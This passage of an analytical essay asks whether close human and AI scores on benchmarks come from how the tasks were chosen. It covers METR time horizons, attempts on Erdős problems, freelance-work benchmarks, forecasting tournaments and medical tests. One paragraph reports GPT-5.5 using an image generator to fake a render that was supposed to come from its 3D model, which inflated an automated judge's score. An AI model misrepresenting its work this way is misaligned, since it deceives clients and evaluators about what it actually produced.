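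SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with their real prices, doesn't fit this pattern. More expensive jobs should take engineers longer, but OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR's author still does not know why. Prices may be a poor guide to working time. But if working time itself did not predict success on these jobs, the logistic curve would be flat and the model would have no meaningful time horizon on them.

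### Level and growth rate

Replying to the task contributor, a METR researcher said they were most confident that growth on METR's tasks is roughly exponential, then in the doubling time, then in the exact horizons, and least confident in how far any of this extends to real software work. If every recorded time were double the true time, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same.

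Witkin replies that the errors vary by task. An expert can hardly be much faster than a newcomer at a ten-second task but may be many times faster at a ten-hour one. METR's scale would then overstate the length of long tasks more than short ones, and growth would look too fast.

This matters less the more the horizon has grown. Suppose the recorded horizon grows 10,000-fold, which is 13.3 doublings at seven months each. If the longest times are five times too long and the shortest are correct, the true growth is 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings, and the doubling time is about eight and a half months. Now suppose the measurement covers only the latest 32-fold growth, which is five doublings, and the whole fivefold error arises within it. The true growth is then 6.4-fold, or 2.7 doublings, and the doubling time is almost twice as long as it seemed. Witkin's objection is therefore a much more serious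 problem for the recent acceleration than for the long-run trend. METR's author concedes that errors in the long tasks, most of which have no human times, could have distorted the acceleration measured in 2025.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* contains an example of such a distortion. For 2024 models, the time horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks but about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks. The SWE-bench task times were annotators' estimates, which seem to have been too low for the easiest tasks. Four tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors an average of 33 minutes. Such errors shorten the measured horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the trend steeper.

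ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for several kinds of uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, long tasks would look too short and growth too slow, the opposite of what Witkin expects.

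Even an accurate doubling time does not mean that machines improve at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for machines than tasks of two minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between late 2023 and early 2025, so the chart exaggerates their progress in those years. It does not exaggerate later growth in the same way, because the models were already past 30 minutes.

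After the January suite appeared, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November also equals about tenfold growth a year, so growth has not yet slowed.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are evidence that machines are weaker at such work than at tasks a program can mark, but one round of tests cannot show whether they are also improving at it more slowly.

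## What can be learned from problems that no person has solved?

METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, so its scale has no natural place for a task that nobody has completed. Mathematics has thousands of these, called open problems. They lie outside the overlap region because every person who has tried one has failed. If a machine solves an open problem, its success cannot result from a tester choosing a task on which people and machines do about equally well.

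A machine that tries a problem no person has solved ties with people if it fails and beats them if it succeeds. P(A ≥ H), the probability that the machine does at least as well as people, is therefore always 100% on these problems and doesn't measure ability. The useful figure is the number of problems machines solve divided by the number they try, but developers have often published only the number solved.

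### Successes without a count of failures

Suppose one company tries 20 open problems and another tries 1,000, and each solves ten and publishes the proofs. Their success rates are 50% and 1%, but the publications look the same. Reporting bias can also make machines appear to improve when they haven't. If machines solve 1% of the problems people give them, and people give them 200 problems one month and 5,000 the next, the number of announced solutions will rise from two to 50.

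Much of the evidence concerns problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than 1,200 of them on a website, which AI developers and hobbyists have used as an informal test. Early in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that people rarely publicized failures on these problems, while successes went viral. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts in which only 1 to 2% had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao estimated that 1 to 2% of the open problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal human help. Both figures describe models that developers have since far surpassed.

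Tao also pointed out that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones had never received serious study. If a problem stayed open for 50 years, the most likely reason was that nobody had really tried it. A neglected problem may be well within human ability, so only solutions to problems that many people have worked on are good evidence that a machine has done something people could not.

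Some supposedly open problems already had solutions. At Christmas 2025, an undergraduate posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem by a language model working alone. Within hours, another user found that Erdős himself had settled the question in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had searched through 700 problems listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

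In May, another Google DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine solved statements belong to only seven problems, and that the team unambiguously resolved four of those seven. A success rate therefore also depends on what counts as one problem.

### A problem that many people had tried

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and most mathematicians agreed. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would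 have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

Neglect cannot explain this result, because the problem was famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers. Reporting bias cannot explain it either. OpenAI found the proof while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the proof would be just as valid if the model had failed on all the others. Unreported failures would only distort estimates of how often machines solve open problems. Luck can lift the best of many test scores above a human baseline, but a correct proof solves the problem even if the search was lucky.

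The disproof therefore refutes the idea that machines succeed only at tasks people can do. Computers had already calculated far more digits of π than anyone could by hand, but they followed known methods. Here the model had to find an approach that specialists had missed for 80 years.

Someone who favours the selection hypothesis could reply that the problem was only just beyond what human mathematicians could do. They improved on the model's result within weeks, and because most of them had believed the conjecture, they may have spent more effort trying to prove it than looking for a counterexample. This is a reasonable argument against concluding that the model is far ahead of mathematicians, but the model still solved a problem that they had not.

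### What the announcements left out

On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an unreleased version of Astra, including solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180. The blogger Willison (2026) reports that no one had made progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade, and that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. He adds that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

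A user of the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. Nobody has confirmed it, but it illustrates how much the unreported number of attempts matters. If it were true and each attempt cost $2,000, OpenAI would have spent $1 million, or $100,000 per solution.

Later that month, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, wrote that most of the evidence did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sum up his criticism as four shortcomings:

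- Developers announce successes and not failures.
- They often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing power they used.
- Outsiders cannot tell how much human mathematicians guided the model.
- Some or all of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that developers do not test different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which model is best or when machines first became able to prove these results.

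### Sixty-eight conjectures fixed in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, addresses these shortcomings. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and required that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. He set no upper limit on difficulty. Bloom admits that the choice is personal, and seven of the problems, for example, concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

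To solve a problem, a model must prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checking program rejects any proof whose statement differs from the official one, so a model cannot pass by proving something easier. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The model works without human help or internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

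At launch, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and versions 5 and 5.1 of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Because Astra solved only two, its true success rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which do not count towards its score. The table includes these attempts as well as those that count.

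| Problem | Outcome | Counted in the score? | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | Yes | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of the Erdős problems that were still open. Astra disproved it during the official run, but doing so cost $405. The run had continued past $300 because the testers did not yet know Astra's prices and had counted its spending at about half the true rate. Once they knew the prices, they removed this solution from the score.

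The repeated attempts also help to separate ability from luck. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while the four other models failed on both. Its lead is therefore probably real, although a score of two against zero would be weak evidence on its own. On most of the remaining problems, Astra made two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and solved none. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

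By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had been solved, according to the latest count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The 25% should not be compared with Astra's 3%, because Astra had one attempt per problem on a small budget, while the count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, after any number of attempts and at any cost. Even so, the rise from five solved problems to 17 in eight weeks means that many of the conjectures Bloom had singled out as especially difficult could be solved with existing methods.

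The rules probably make machines look less able than they are, because a model may find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the Lean library lacked. A model that had to produce the Lean version for $300 might well have failed, and would then have scored zero even if it had found the disproof.

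### Problems that people had solved but not published

When a machine fails on an open problem, nobody knows how much the failure reflects the machine's ability, because the problem may be far beyond any current method or the standard axioms of mathematics may not settle it. The First Proof project avoids this difficulty by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have never posted online. Every problem therefore has a proof that a model cannot have read. However, people can solve all of these problems, which limits their use for testing the selection claim, since success on them cannot show that machines go beyond what people can do.

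The first batch of ten problems appeared in February 2026. According to The Sociable, public models confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also tried all ten with an internal model. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them. Human experts worked alongside the company's models, although the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from AI. Outsiders therefore had to judge how much the experts had contributed, which is the third shortcoming on Tao's list.

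For the second batch, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, using models that were public by 28 May. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution received a passing grade, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, says the best single model got six or seven right, so combining the four systems added at most one problem.

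Astra was newer than the models in this test but solved only 3% of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, so the lower figure must come mostly from differences in the problems and rules. First Proof uses problems with short, already known proofs, and accepts proofs in ordinary language, including those that need minor revisions. FrontierMath Erdős uses well-known problems that specialists have failed to solve, and accepts only complete proofs in Lean. Neither percentage is a general success rate for AI in mathematics.

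### Four thousand attempts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems across mathematics, all produced by an internal model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a mathematician, says the event became known as the "Mathpocalypse". This time the company also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore produced results on about 9% of them.

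The rate is lower under a stricter definition of success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions covered about 6% of the problems tried. At release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, equal to about 4% of the problems tried, and OpenAI promised to add more. Within days, the company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

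The release also provides some evidence that machines can solve more than obscure problems. It includes proofs for 90 (18%) of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. The model had results on at most about 8% of the other problems OpenAI tried. Important problems are less likely to have been neglected, though they are not necessarily harder. By contrast, successes in the database from early 2026 had clustered among the easier problems.

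OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This figure covers only the successes. If each failed attempt used the same amount, the total would be about 32 hours per result, and failed attempts may well run longer. In the most famous result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues suspect that this proof took far more than three hours, because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

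OpenAI says that most of its results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The company published the prompts for only ten results, so readers cannot check whether the other prompts contained useful hints from people. The table compares what each source of evidence controls for.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, October | FrontierMath Erdős at launch | First Proof, second batch |
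|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | Not disclosed | About 4,000 | 68 | 10 |
| Problems solved | 10 | 372, some only in part | 2 by the best model | 7 by at least one of four systems |
| Cost | Under $2,000 per solution | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | At most $300 per attempt | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem |
| Who ran the models | The developer | The developer | Epoch AI | The organizers |
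| Had people solved the problems? | No | No | No | Yes, but not in public |
| How testers checked proofs | Lean | Lean for 42% at release | Lean | Expert referees |

### No human comparison on equal terms

None of these tests shows how people would do with the same time and money. Few mathematicians would expect to solve even one of Bloom's 68 conjectures in 72 hours, so GPT-6 Astra would probably beat almost anyone on those terms. In practice, though, mathematicians spend months or years on a problem, build on one another's partial results and choose problems that suit them. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI had much success with Erdős problems, Bloom changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved, although some of these changes only recorded rediscovered older proofs. Contests set for people give both sides the same problems and time limit, but somebody has already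 solved those problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the cost of a solution under their rules at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3%. That might pay a mathematician for a month or two. A fair comparison would require knowing how many problems of this calibre mathematicians solve per year of work, including the years that produced nothing. Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts, so reporting bias affects the human side of the comparison too.

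Lists of open problems also leave out every problem that people have already solved. A machine that could prove exactly what mathematicians have proved would score 0% on such a list. Another machine might solve 3% of the list but fail on thousands of theorems that any specialist can prove. The score measures what a machine adds to human achievement, so it cannot show that machines and people are equally able.

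The choice of mathematics is itself a selection effect. OpenAI calls it a particularly clear testbed for reasoning because its problems are precise and people can check a proposed proof. Most Erdős problems also belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas. FrontierMath Erdős is narrower still, since it can include only conjectures that its makers can state in Lean. No program can certify an answer to an open question in history or medicine. Easy checking also helps developers train models, so machines may have surpassed people in mathematics earlier than they will in other fields.

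Even within mathematics, a list of conjectures tests only part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that it is often much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result on the way to a theorem) than to prove the lemma. In FrontierMath Erdős, somebody has already found the statement of each problem, and the model only has to prove or disprove it.

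## Do the results hold on tasks that were not chosen for closeness?

Few people settle conjectures for a living, so a comparison that covers ordinary work needs other tasks. These tasks also allow a more direct test of the selection hypothesis. If human and machine scores are close because testers picked tasks on which the two perform similarly, the gap should be wider on tasks picked for another reason, such as how much employers pay for the work.

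### Samples of paid work

OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval from economically important jobs, using selection rules that do not depend on how well machines perform. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector, it takes the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital, which gives 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

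For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled files from a person and a model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in 47.6% of cases. This is further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour and a model as good as the person would therefore score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties (an invented figure), it would score 60%, from 40% wins and 20% ties. The judges could sometimes guess which file came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

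For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers. They ruled out 21 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and ended up with 240 projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, in 23 categories. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI system succeeds on a project if at least two of three evaluators decide that its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark launched, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

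| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| How the designers chose tasks | Digital occupations with the highest total wages in the largest sectors | Finished freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Human comparison | One professional's file, unlabelled | One professional's finished project, used as the reference |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | None in OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra | 15.8% (July 2026) |
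| What the designers left out | Physical work, communication between people, proprietary software | Physical work, teamwork, contact with clients |

Two samples of paid work from the same year therefore gave opposite impressions. The choice of models does not explain this, because both tests included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success rates on the freelance projects did not fall as human working time rose, so the projects' length, an average of 28.9 hours, probably does not explain the results. Time horizons assume that success rates fall with length, so they fit these projects poorly. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished some coding that would take a person hours.

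The kind of work matters more. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the prompt contains all the context. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their own study often require 3D modelling, video or sound, where an agent has to operate specialist software and check the result by looking or listening. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files or similar technical faults, and 36% were incomplete. In one case, the client asked for an eight-minute video and the agent delivered eight seconds. The few successes included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval's tasks, as well as logos and sound effects.

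The human comparison is also stricter in the Remote Labor Index. Freelancers sold samples of work they had already completed, and few would offer a job that had gone badly. The human success rate is therefore 100% by construction. If a second freelancer attempted each brief, some attempts would presumably fail, but nobody has measured how many. The evaluators also knew which file was the human's. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of it at random would agree about 95% of the time.

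By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the gain came from a better set-up. The Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would. It set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

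The Decoder reported Fable 5's first published score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Depending on how Fable 5 did on the 22 missing projects, its full score could have been anywhere from 14.6% to about 24%. Limits on a selection effect can rarely be calculated so easily in this field. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes in 240, so the missing projects hardly changed the result.

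Scores on the two benchmarks still differ widely, with the best Remote Labor Index score in July 2026 a third of what an older model had reached on GDPval at launch. GDPval has become less prominent since. OpenAI included no GDPval score in the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September, but it did include professional tests with more room for improvement, such as AutomationBench, on which the model scored 41.4%. Artificial Analysis still runs the GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Turn counts measure how efficiently a model works, not whether a professional would prefer the result.

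GDPval is evidence against the strongest form of the selection hypothesis, because machines came fairly close to professionals on tasks that nobody chose for closeness. But its designers chose tasks that a person can do alone at a computer from complete instructions. On freelance projects, where these restrictions are partly relaxed, machines succeed much less often. So a sample of tasks can be representative of wages and still favour machines.

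### When a large part of a task is not enough

Epoch AI used a narrower sample drawn from its own employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they expect of their colleagues. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the marking scheme. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee.

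The two results are compatible. Suppose a machine writes 20 reports, each with ten requirements, and meets six or seven of the requirements in every report. It would earn about 65% of the marks, but an employer who needs all ten requirements met would accept none of the reports. Whether the machine seems close to people or far behind depends on whether the tester gives credit for parts of a task. Epoch AI is also one small employer whose staff study AI, so its tasks are a poor guide to work in a law firm or a warehouse.

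A much larger sample comes from O\*NET, the American government's database of occupational tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on over 6,000 of its tasks. They found that machines improved gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on a few at a time. If that is right, a crossing point on one benchmark usually marks an arbitrary moment in a gradual climb. However, they included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding does not extend to jobs that machines have not begun to do.

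Automated marking introduces another bias. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models, but it scored newer models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing machines with one another, but using it to compare machines with people would have overstated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold.

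### Contests and examinations written for people

The problem setters of the International Mathematical Olympiad choose problems that separate the best young mathematicians from the rest, so they filter on human ability but not on machine ability. In the invented model of independent abilities, filtering on only one side left an average gap of 5.2, compared with 2.0 when filtering on both. If how hard a problem is for humans were unrelated to how hard it is for machines, a machine would usually score close to zero or close to full marks at such a contest.

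The machines scored 28, 35 and 42 points from 2024 to 2026, equivalent to complete solutions of four, five and six of the six problems. The contest was close for about two years before the machines reached the maximum score. This fits the idea that machines perform close to people only briefly before passing them, at least on problems of this kind. The organizers did not make the contest close, and they could not have prevented machines from overtaking nearly all the contestants.

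Selection still affects which contests enter the record. A developer who expected a score of zero would have had little reason to announce an entry, so the best-known series starts at silver-medal level. The problems are also all ones that a talented pupil can solve in a few hours and an examiner can mark, so even a contest that fairly samples its own kind of problem can be a very poor sample of mathematics as a whole.

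Another weakness of examinations is that old papers and their answers circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. MMLU, which had no rule that models must fail each question, shows how quickly scores can rise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, close to the ceiling of about 93% that faulty questions impose. By contrast, scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which selects questions that models fail, began at 13.4%, and OpenAI reports 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra without tools.

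MMLU is therefore evidence that machines can do very well on academic questions that were not selected to be hard for them. It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from memorization. Memorization is less of a concern with the Olympiad, which uses new problems every year.

### Forecasts about events that have not happened

Forecasting removes the problem of leaked answers, because nobody knows the answer when the question is set. In the Metaculus tournaments, AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions about politics, business, science and other fields. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

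Metaculus takes two precautions that most comparisons lack. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them, and it picks the ten bots for the machine team by their results on questions the professionals did not answer. A bot therefore cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions both sides answered, which avoids the bias of taking the best of many scores.

The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, as Wilson reports it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For scale, the best professional in spring 2026 averaged about 25 points more per question than the other entrants.

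| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap seemed to widen until mid-2025, although Metaculus notes that the true gap could have stayed at about 15 points through all four of those seasons. It had nearly closed by spring 2026. The 95% confidence intervals for the second quarter of 2025 (−28.6 to −11.4) and spring 2026 (−4.9 to 2.4) do not overlap, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

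The statistical tie in summer does not show that the teams are equal. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the comparison could have missed a moderate lead for either side. The further change since spring is also too small to distinguish from chance.

In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the averages were close. The bots did better on questions that ask for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although the samples were small and only nine questions were multiple-choice. The number of individual professionals in the top ten fell from nine in spring to six in summer.

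These tournaments are hard to reconcile with the idea that task selection alone produces close scores. Metaculus chose questions in much the same way in 2025, when people had a clear lead, and in 2026, when they did not. If its choice of questions guaranteed a close contest, the earlier contests should have been close too. The questions do have to be uncertain, which limits how far apart good forecasters' scores can be. On a coin toss, for example, the best possible forecast is 50%, which a beginner can match. But the 20-point gap in 2025 is evidence that skill could still make a large difference to scores.

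### Open contests and market prices

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, people finished first and second and an AI third, on about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led on 20 August with 661 points, and the best person had 621. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places at that time. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems held the top two places when the season ended in September, and that it was the first time an AI had won the Cup.

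De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now considers them close. He has an interest in the outcome because he has been working with Preseen, the AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, though the standings are public.

Finishing first among many entrants on about fifty questions takes luck as well as skill. The Cup is therefore weaker evidence than the team comparison, for which Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions. Bots in the Cup also compete against whoever enters, rather than a fixed team of professionals.

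Several AI systems have reached statistical parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but for questions from prediction markets, the benchmark gives forecasters the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results, 442 scored worse than the price, and none scored better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, and the median superforecaster came closest.

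Two forecasters who copy the market price will have identical scores, however much their own abilities differ. Parity on market questions may therefore mean only that people and machines both know when to trust the market, which is a useful skill but different from working out a probability from the news.

The objection has less force for ForecastBench's questions about statistical series. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in its preliminary results. It also points out that the questions suit language models, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which would remove the need to extrapolate from the human forecasts of 2024.

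### Doctors and the patients they usually see

Medicine has no single series of scores like those in forecasting. Researchers choose their own cases, and journals choose which studies to publish. Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, reviewed studies of models that combine medical images with text. They found that doctors diagnosed more accurately when they used such a model, but the evidence conflicted on whether the models can diagnose patients on their own.

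Differences in case selection could produce such a conflict even if every study were accurate. Many researchers test models on written questions like those in medical exams. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested three models on 100 educational case descriptions, and warn that exam-level performance does not establish that a model is reliable and safe in a laboratory. An exam question normally contains the necessary facts and has one agreed answer, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom, have two illnesses at once or have nothing wrong.

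A test with too few questions to detect a difference between doctors and machines can also make them look equal. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support*, a study of breast cancer care, found no significant difference between any language model and any group of doctors on questions of diagnosis and treatment. Senior doctors averaged 2.81, the weakest model averaged 2.35, and the best model scored 3, apparently the full mark, on every question. Because the test could not statistically distinguish even the weakest model from the doctors, it is poor evidence that the other models are equal to them.

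Other researchers focus on unusual illnesses. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tested models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease of the cartilage. Using equal numbers makes it possible to study both diseases, though no ordinary clinic sees them equally often.

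Whether a human or a machine scores higher can depend on the mix of cases. In an invented example, a doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of common illnesses and 30% of rare ones, while a machine correctly diagnoses 90% of the common ones and 60% of the rare ones. If half of the test cases are rare, the machine scores 75% and the doctor 62.5%. If one case in a hundred is rare, the doctor scores 94.4% and the machine 89.7%. Their scores are equal when one case in seven is rare.

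Tests that include only rare diseases have the additional problem of ignoring false alarms. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, reviewed research on such diagnoses from 2020 onwards and call the existing evidence fragmented. Suppose that ten of 10,000 patients have a certain rare disease, and a machine detects eight of them but also suspects it in 2% of the healthy majority. A test on the ten patients gives the machine 80%. In the whole group, about 200 of its 208 alarms are false. (These numbers are invented too.)

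A hospital could avoid much of this selection by testing the machine on every patient who arrives in a given month. Retrospective studies, which use cases doctors have already treated, can come closer to that than exam questions do. *Performance evaluation of large language models* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in emergency medicine and compares the models with junior doctors. But medical records contain only the symptoms somebody asked about and the tests somebody ordered, so a machine that reads them starts from work doctors have already done.

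*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) makes the choice of task a central objection to reports that language models outperform doctors. In the studies it criticizes, doctors had to diagnose a patient solely from another clinician's written summary. They could not examine the patient, notice how the patient looked or ask further questions. The article argues that this forces doctors to compete on the machine's "home turf" and makes the conclusions scientifically invalid.

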